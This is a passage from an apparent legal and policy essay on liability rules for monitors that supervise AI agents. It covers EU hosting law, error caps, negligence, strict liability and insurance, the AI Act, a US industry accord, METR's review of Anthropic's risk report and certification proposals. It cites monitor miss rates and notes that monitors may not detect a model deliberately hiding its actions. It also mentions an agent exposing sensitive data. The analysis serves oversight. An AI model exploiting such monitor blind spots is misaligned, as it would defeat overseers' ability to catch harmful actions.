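Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content stored by a user if the host has no actual knowledge of it. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. To keep this protection after gaining such knowledge or awareness, the host must "expeditiously" remove the content or disable access to it. A user's notice can give the host this knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality from the notice without a detailed legal examination.

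Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users store or to search for illegal activity. A host that doesn't search can therefore keep its protection for content it never discovers. On its own, this would discourage hosts from running supervisors, because any search might give them knowledge of illegal content and a duty to act. Article 7 reduces that problem by providing that a host doesn't lose its protection solely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content "in good faith and in a diligent manner".

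Under the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, a diligent host that uses automated tools should take reasonable measures to ensure that they are reliable enough to limit errors as far as possible. Those errors include false alarms, so a host that removed lawful posts indiscriminately might have trouble relying on Article 7 when it missed an unlawful one.

It is less clear when a score from the host's own software amounts to knowledge. Suppose a classifier gives a post a 60% chance of being illegal, the threshold for removal is 80% and no person looks at the post. A claimant could argue that the host had specific information about that post and ignored it. The host could answer that a probability doesn't make illegality apparent, which is strongest as a defence when precision is low. If 99 of every 100 flagged posts are lawful, a flag is weak evidence that any one of them is illegal.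 Treating each flag as knowledge would also encourage hosts to delete everything above a low score or to stop searching, which Article 7 seems intended to prevent. The host's position is much weaker once a reviewer has read the post and recognised it as illegal.

Court orders and data protection law limit the excuse. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that a national court can order a host to remove copies of a post the national court has found unlawful, including versions with essentially the same meaning, if automated tools can find them without the host making its own legal assessment. In *Russmedia* (2025), the same court held that an online marketplace couldn't use the hosting exemption to escape its duties under data protection law. The marketplace had to identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them.

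Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A platform might therefore not be liable for any of a million illegal posts but still be fined because its moderation hardly worked in one language. This resembles FinCEN's distinction between isolated and systemic failures, although the Act makes addressing systemic risks a separate duty.

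### Telling isolated misses from gaps

The number of misses alone doesn't distinguish an imperfect supervisor from one with a gap. A supervisor with a 10% miss rate should miss about 50 of 500 known violations, and if those 50 are scattered across customers and payment types, they are weak evidence of bad design. But suppose it missed all five known violations in one payment type. If its misses were independent, the chance of that would be

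$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. Even if the bank had 200 payment types with five known violations each, the chance that at least one would look this bad through luck is only about 0.2%. A missing data feed or an unsuitable rule is a much likelier explanation.

Misses can also cluster when a system is well run, for example because criminals have found a new method that the system's designers couldn't reasonably have foreseen. In that case, the operator's excuse depends mainly on what it does after discovering the cluster.

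Testing can therefore put an operator at a legal disadvantage, since it can no longer claim not to have known about any gap it finds. U.S. Bank stopped testing below its thresholds when the results were bad. FinCEN's proposal would reduce the benefit of stopping, because examiners would ask whether a bank "knows or should know" that inadequate resources are undermining its programme. A bank that abandoned its tests would have trouble arguing that it couldn't have known. An EU host, by contrast, has no general duty to search. Article 7 protects it if it tests its supervisor, but having no supervisor may still be legally safer.

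How quickly an operator repairs a gap also matters. FinCEN expects banks to address warnings "reasonably", and the Digital Services Act requires hosts to act "expeditiously", but neither sets a number of days. If a gap lets through 20 violations a month, closing it within two months limits the missed violations to 40. If it stays open for 75 months, as TD Bank's did, the total reaches 1,500.

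## Liability rules compared, with AI monitors as the test

A liability rule influences a supervisor's threshold by determining how much of each error's cost the operator pays. Suppose a company's AI agents take 100,000 actions, ten of which are violations, and the monitor checking them has three possible settings. A false alarm costs society 1 unit and a miss costs 2,000.

| Setting | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total |
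|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5% | 5% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| B | 1% | 15% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| C | 0.1% | 40% | 100 | 8,000 | 8,100 |
| No monitor | 0% | 100% | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Setting B is best for society, but the operator looks only at its own share of the costs.

| The operator pays | Its cost at A | At B | At C | It picks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| All of both costs | 6,000 | 4,000 | 8,100 | B |
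| A tenth of false-alarm costs, all miss costs | 1,500 | 3,100 | 8,010 | A |
| All false-alarm costs, a tenth of miss costs | 5,100 | 1,300 | 900 | C |
| A tenth of both costs | 600 | 400 | 810 | B |

The choice of setting depends on the ratio between the two shares. Moving from B to A adds about 4,000 false alarms and prevents one miss. Moving from C to B adds about 900 and prevents 2.5 misses, or 360 false alarms per miss. The operator therefore picks B whenever a miss costs it between 360 and 4,000 times as much as a false alarm. Since the true ratio is 2,000, that condition becomes

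$$0.18 < \frac{\text{operator's share of miss costs}}{\text{operator's share of false-alarm costs}} < 2.$$

Lawmakers don't have to make the operator pay for everything to get the right threshold, as long as the two shares are roughly equal.

But an operator that pays only a small share of the costs of false alarms and misses has little reason to build a better monitor. Suppose a new monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 10% would cut the total cost from 4,000 to 2,500. It would be worth buying at a price of 500. An operator that pays a tenth of both costs would save only 150, so it would keep the old monitor, and its threshold would still look sensible to a regulator.

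For AI agents, the shares depend on whom the agent can hurt. When a coding agent might delete its user's own files, the user's company suffers from both kinds of error, so it has good reason to choose the setting carefully. It has less reason when outsiders bear the harm. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours. Those users had no say in how strictly Meta supervised the agent.

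### A numeric limit on errors

The most direct rule is to cap error rates. Engineers already do this for automatic shutdown systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. IEC 61508, an international standard for such equipment, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that must act no more than about once a year, each level caps the average probability that the system will fail when needed. The last column applies the formula from the measurement section for a test without a miss.

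| Level | Probability of failure must be below | Test cases without a failure needed to show this (95% confidence) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Engineers rarely need 30,000 tests, because they can calculate the probability from how often the parts break. If a valve sticks at a random moment between two inspections, it stays stuck for half the interval on average. With a failure rate $\lambda$ and an inspection interval $T$,

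$$\text{probability of failure on demand} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

A valve that sticks once in a million hours, with a yearly inspection, has a probability of about 0.44%, which is within the limit for level 2. Monthly inspections reduce that to 0.04%, within the limit for level 3. (The standard also has requirements for the system's design, so the number alone doesn't earn the level.)

None of this applies to a learned classifier. A classifier doesn't wear out, and if it misclassifies a command today, it will misclassify the same command after any number of inspections. Its miss rate depends on which violations it encounters, and an adversary can influence that. Anthropic's auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out, 17% of a set of real cases and 81% of violations in ambiguous tasks. Only the first figure would meet the cap for level 1.

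IEC 61508 prescribes development methods to limit design faults, including software bugs, instead of the failure probability calculations it uses for random hardware faults. At every safety integrity level except the lowest, its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults.

A cap on misses would also be costly in the example. The level 1 limit of 10% would allow only setting A, which costs society 2,000 more than B. The integrity levels don't cap false alarms, because shutting down a plant unnecessarily is usually expensive but safe. An AI monitor could therefore meet even the level 4 limit by blocking everything, at a cost to society of almost 100,000.

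Capping false alarms at 1% and misses at 15% would produce B, which is the cheapest setting only while the base rate of violations stays the same. If violations became ten times rarer, C would be cheapest, and if they became ten times more common, A would be. The regulator would have to keep revising both caps.

Operators could also pass by testing their monitors mostly on obvious violations, which would lower the measured miss rate.

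Numeric limits make more sense for the parts of a monitor that do fail like hardware. A regulator could cap the share of actions that run while the monitor is down, or the share that never reach it, and an operator can measure both without knowing which actions were violations. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. Depending on the cause, a routine count of what the classifier had checked might have exposed the gap much sooner.

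### A duty of reasonable process

Courts could instead hold operators liable only for carelessness. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand described carelessness as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. By that test, an operator at setting C is careless, because moving to B would cost 900 in false alarms and prevent 5,000 in misses. An operator at B isn't careless for refusing to move to A, which would cost 4,000 and prevent only 2,000.

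A court that knew all these numbers would therefore choose B, and would also require the better monitor once it was available. Real courts know much less. They see the person harmed by a miss, but not the hundreds of users whose work a stricter setting would have interrupted, so in hindsight they may demand too strict a setting.

Partly for this reason, financial regulators usually look at whether a system's design was reasonable, as the previous section described. For AI monitors, this approach would catch the worst failures but might not distinguish between A, B and C, because a competent compliance department could write a respectable justification for any of them.

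This duty can become stricter as precautions get cheaper, without a change in the law. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its "constitutional classifiers", which check what its models write, from 23% to about 1% by running a light check before the heavier one. A small company might reasonably refuse a precaution that adds 23% to its computing bill but would struggle to justify refusing one that adds 1%.

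The main weakness is that once an operator meets the standard at B, it pays nothing for the 3,000 units of harm from its remaining misses, so it gains nothing by preventing them until a court or regulator raises the standard. Regulators are also likely to learn about better monitors later than the companies that could build them.

### Immunity with conditions

Existing immunities in US law mostly cover one kind of error, with only loose conditions on accuracy. In the example, an operator with full immunity for false alarms alone could block every action and owe nothing, since it would never miss anything. Blocking everything would cost society five times as much as having no monitor. With full immunity for misses alone, the operator's cheapest option would be to switch the monitor off.

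The outcome of conditional immunity depends on its conditions. If the law grants immunity only to operators that meet an error limit, it has all the measurement problems of a numeric cap. If it requires good procedures, it has the weaknesses of a duty of reasonable process. Unlike a cap or a duty, the conditions are optional. An operator that doesn't meet them breaks no law but faces ordinary liability. This is useful when regulators aren't sure that their conditions suit everyone, because a company with an unusual but effective monitor can keep it and accept the risk of liability.

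Immunity also leaves victims without compensation. Society may accept that for a one-unit false alarm, but it's harder to defend when a miss has ruined someone.

### Strict liability with insurance

Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm from every error, however careful it was. If it really does pay for every error, it picks B and buys the better monitor, and no court has to decide what a reasonable threshold is. The operator can also test for misses without creating evidence that it knew about a fault, because it would owe the same damages if it hadn't known. (A test could still lead victims to claims they wouldn't otherwise have made.)

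In practice the operator wouldn't pay for every error. Few people will sue over a false alarm that costs them 1 unit. If every miss leads to payment but only a tenth of false alarms do, the operator moves to A. A small automatic payment for each confirmed false alarm would help, though it wouldn't reach people who never complain.

A company may also be unable to pay for a disaster. Suppose one miss in a thousand causes a loss of two million and the rest cause none, so the average miss costs 2,000. A company with assets of 200,000 can lose only a tenth of the two million. Its own expected cost per miss is 200, so it picks C. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

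Compulsory insurance corrects this problem if the insurer can see which setting the company uses. A fair premium for misses would be 1,000 at A, 3,000 at B and 8,000 at C. After adding the cost of false alarms, the company would again choose B. If the insurer can't see the setting and charges everyone the same, the company has no reason to prevent misses.

AI monitors are also awkward to insure because many companies may use the same one. Insurers can pay claims because most of their customers don't have an accident in the same month. If an update gives a popular monitor a new blind spot, thousands of customers could suffer losses at once, and the other customers' premiums wouldn't cover them.

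Strict liability works best for harms that victims notice, can trace to the agent and can put a price on, such as a leak of customer records. It works poorly for harms that nobody would trace and for catastrophes that no insurer could pay for. In those cases a regulator has to examine the monitoring before any harm occurs.

### The EU AI Act

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act come closest to a rule for AI monitors. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, override it and stop it. An automated monitor can help the overseer but can't replace them. Companies that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

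Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life, along with robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no error rate. Developers must state in the instructions the accuracy level and the metrics they used, so a company that stated a 15% miss rate and delivered 40% would have trouble showing that it had complied. But the article doesn't specify which test cases the figure should come from, which matters at least as much as the metric.

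Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The human oversight duties haven't changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the postponement only gave the EU more time.

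Many AI monitors will remain outside both articles even then. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness but exempts detecting financial fraud. It also includes monitoring workers' behaviour, but usually not checking a coding agent's commands with a classifier. If the agent itself has a high-risk use, its developer might rely on a monitor to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements. Fines for breaking the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

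### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product. Even a manufacturer that wasn't careless must compensate people for harm from a defective product, and it can't exclude this liability by contract.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not property or data that people use only for work. If a monitor lets an agent erase someone's family photos, that person may have a claim. A company that loses its customer database this way has no claim under the directive, and neither does a person who loses only time or money because the monitor wrongly blocked a payment. Developers will therefore bear more of the cost of some misses and hardly any more of the cost of false alarms. In the example,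 this pushes them towards A, but only for monitors whose misses can hurt consumers.

The directive doesn't set an error rate either. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One miss doesn't prove a defect, since even a good monitor misses some violations. Under the directive, a product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The rule is therefore less strict in practice than its name suggests, because a developer at setting B could argue that it owes nothing for its misses, even though it could have bought the better monitor.

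The rules on evidence may have more effect. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Article 15 could count as such a requirement once it applies. A developer that keeps good records of its monitor's misses and its own responses to them will find it easier to defend itself.

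Businesses that suffer losses must rely on their contracts and on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The voluntary accord in the United States

The United States has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

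The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones the companies agreed to in December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

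None of these commitments includes an error rate, and the companies write the minimum standards themselves. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor in December and keep its promise without ever receiving a report. The accord could still affect liability indirectly. If most leading developers adopt similar standards, a court could treat them as evidence of what a careful developer does, and a company that fell below its own published standard would have trouble arguing that its process was reasonable.

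### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring evidence

An external auditor would have to judge whether a developer's evidence about its monitors is good enough. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, has already attempted something similar. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer doesn't want) as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. It bases this rating on eight claims, some about the models' abilities and character and others about whether safeguards such as monitoring would prevent harm. The report describes catastrophic harm as "likely" to be mitigated in some scenarios and "somewhat likely" in others. An appendix covers how Anthropic monitors its internal agents.

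In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

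Whether a conclusion is correct and whether the evidence for it is adequate are separate questions, and the difference matters for liability. Under strict liability, Anthropic would owe nothing as long as no harm occurred, but under a duty of reasonable process, it could be at fault for relying on weak evidence even if the risk was low. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the conclusion could be wrong for the next model, while a certificate based on it might remain valid for years.

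Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had similarly found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

The terms of the October review limit what readers can conclude from it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Since Anthropic let a critical review through, there is little reason to suspect that it softened this one, but readers can't know whether it would have allowed a harsher one.

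METR has had better access since. Anthropic announced in October that it would give six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team and would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). More access doesn't necessarily mean more public evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and share its overall conclusions.

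Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to leave it. METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These objections are stronger against METR as a substitute for a regulator than against the October review, which criticised Anthropic's evidence anyway. But they become more serious if an outside assessment starts to decide who can sue, because the developer then has far more to lose from an unfavourable one.

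### A safe harbour earned through verification

Some proposals would give outside assessments that legal force. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield suggested "regulatory markets", in which governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, who compete to supervise AI companies. Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 California bill, SB 813, took up a version of the idea. The state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models and applications. In an early version of the bill, developers could use the certificate as a defence if sued over an injury or property damage that a certified model had caused.

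Supporters argue that private experts can update a technical standard faster than a legislature can, and that developers would know in advance what the law requires. The certificate would also give developers a reason to accept demanding requirements. In the example, an operator that pays for all its errors has costs of 4,000 at setting B. Suppose a certificate removes its liability for misses, but the certifying body insists on the better monitor. The operator would then pay 1,000 (500 for the monitor and 500 for false alarms) plus the certifier's fee. It would accept, and society would get the better monitor without a regulator designing it.

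By the same arithmetic, if another licensed body certifies setting C, the operator pays only 100 for false alarms plus the fee. It will choose the more lenient certifier, and total costs will rise to 8,100, most of which falls on people who can no longer sue. Under SB 813, the attorney general could have withdrawn a certifier's licence, but only after noticing that its standards were too low, and the state would have had as much trouble as everyone else in detecting the monitors' misses.

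Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to current verification plans on more basic grounds, arguing that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Until such standards exist, a certificate would mostly record the certifier's opinion. Cotra wants the evidence itself made public so that outside researchers can develop them.

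Her objection applies less to ordinary monitoring errors than to loss of control. A certifier can plant known violations and count how many the monitor misses. If the monitor's true miss rate is 15%, a test with about 370 planted violations would have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 20%. The certifier would have to keep the cases secret, draw them from realistic work and repeat the test after major updates. It could also require the figures on coverage and human review that GovAI has asked developers to publish. These measures would not show how well the monitor detects a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

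A weaker legal reward for certification would reduce the damage from a bad certificate. A court could presume that a certified developer had been careful but let the victim prove otherwise, for example by showing that the developer had hidden a known gap. The law could also limit the protection to isolated misses, or make the certifier pay part of any damages. If the certifier paid a tenth of miss costs, it could expect to pay 800 if it certified C and 200 if it insisted on the better monitor, and its fees would have to reflect that.

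SB 813 did not get past the Senate's appropriations committee in 2025. Its two-year session ended in 2026, when unfinished California bills lapse. A federal law could also override a state scheme of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The draft would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules.
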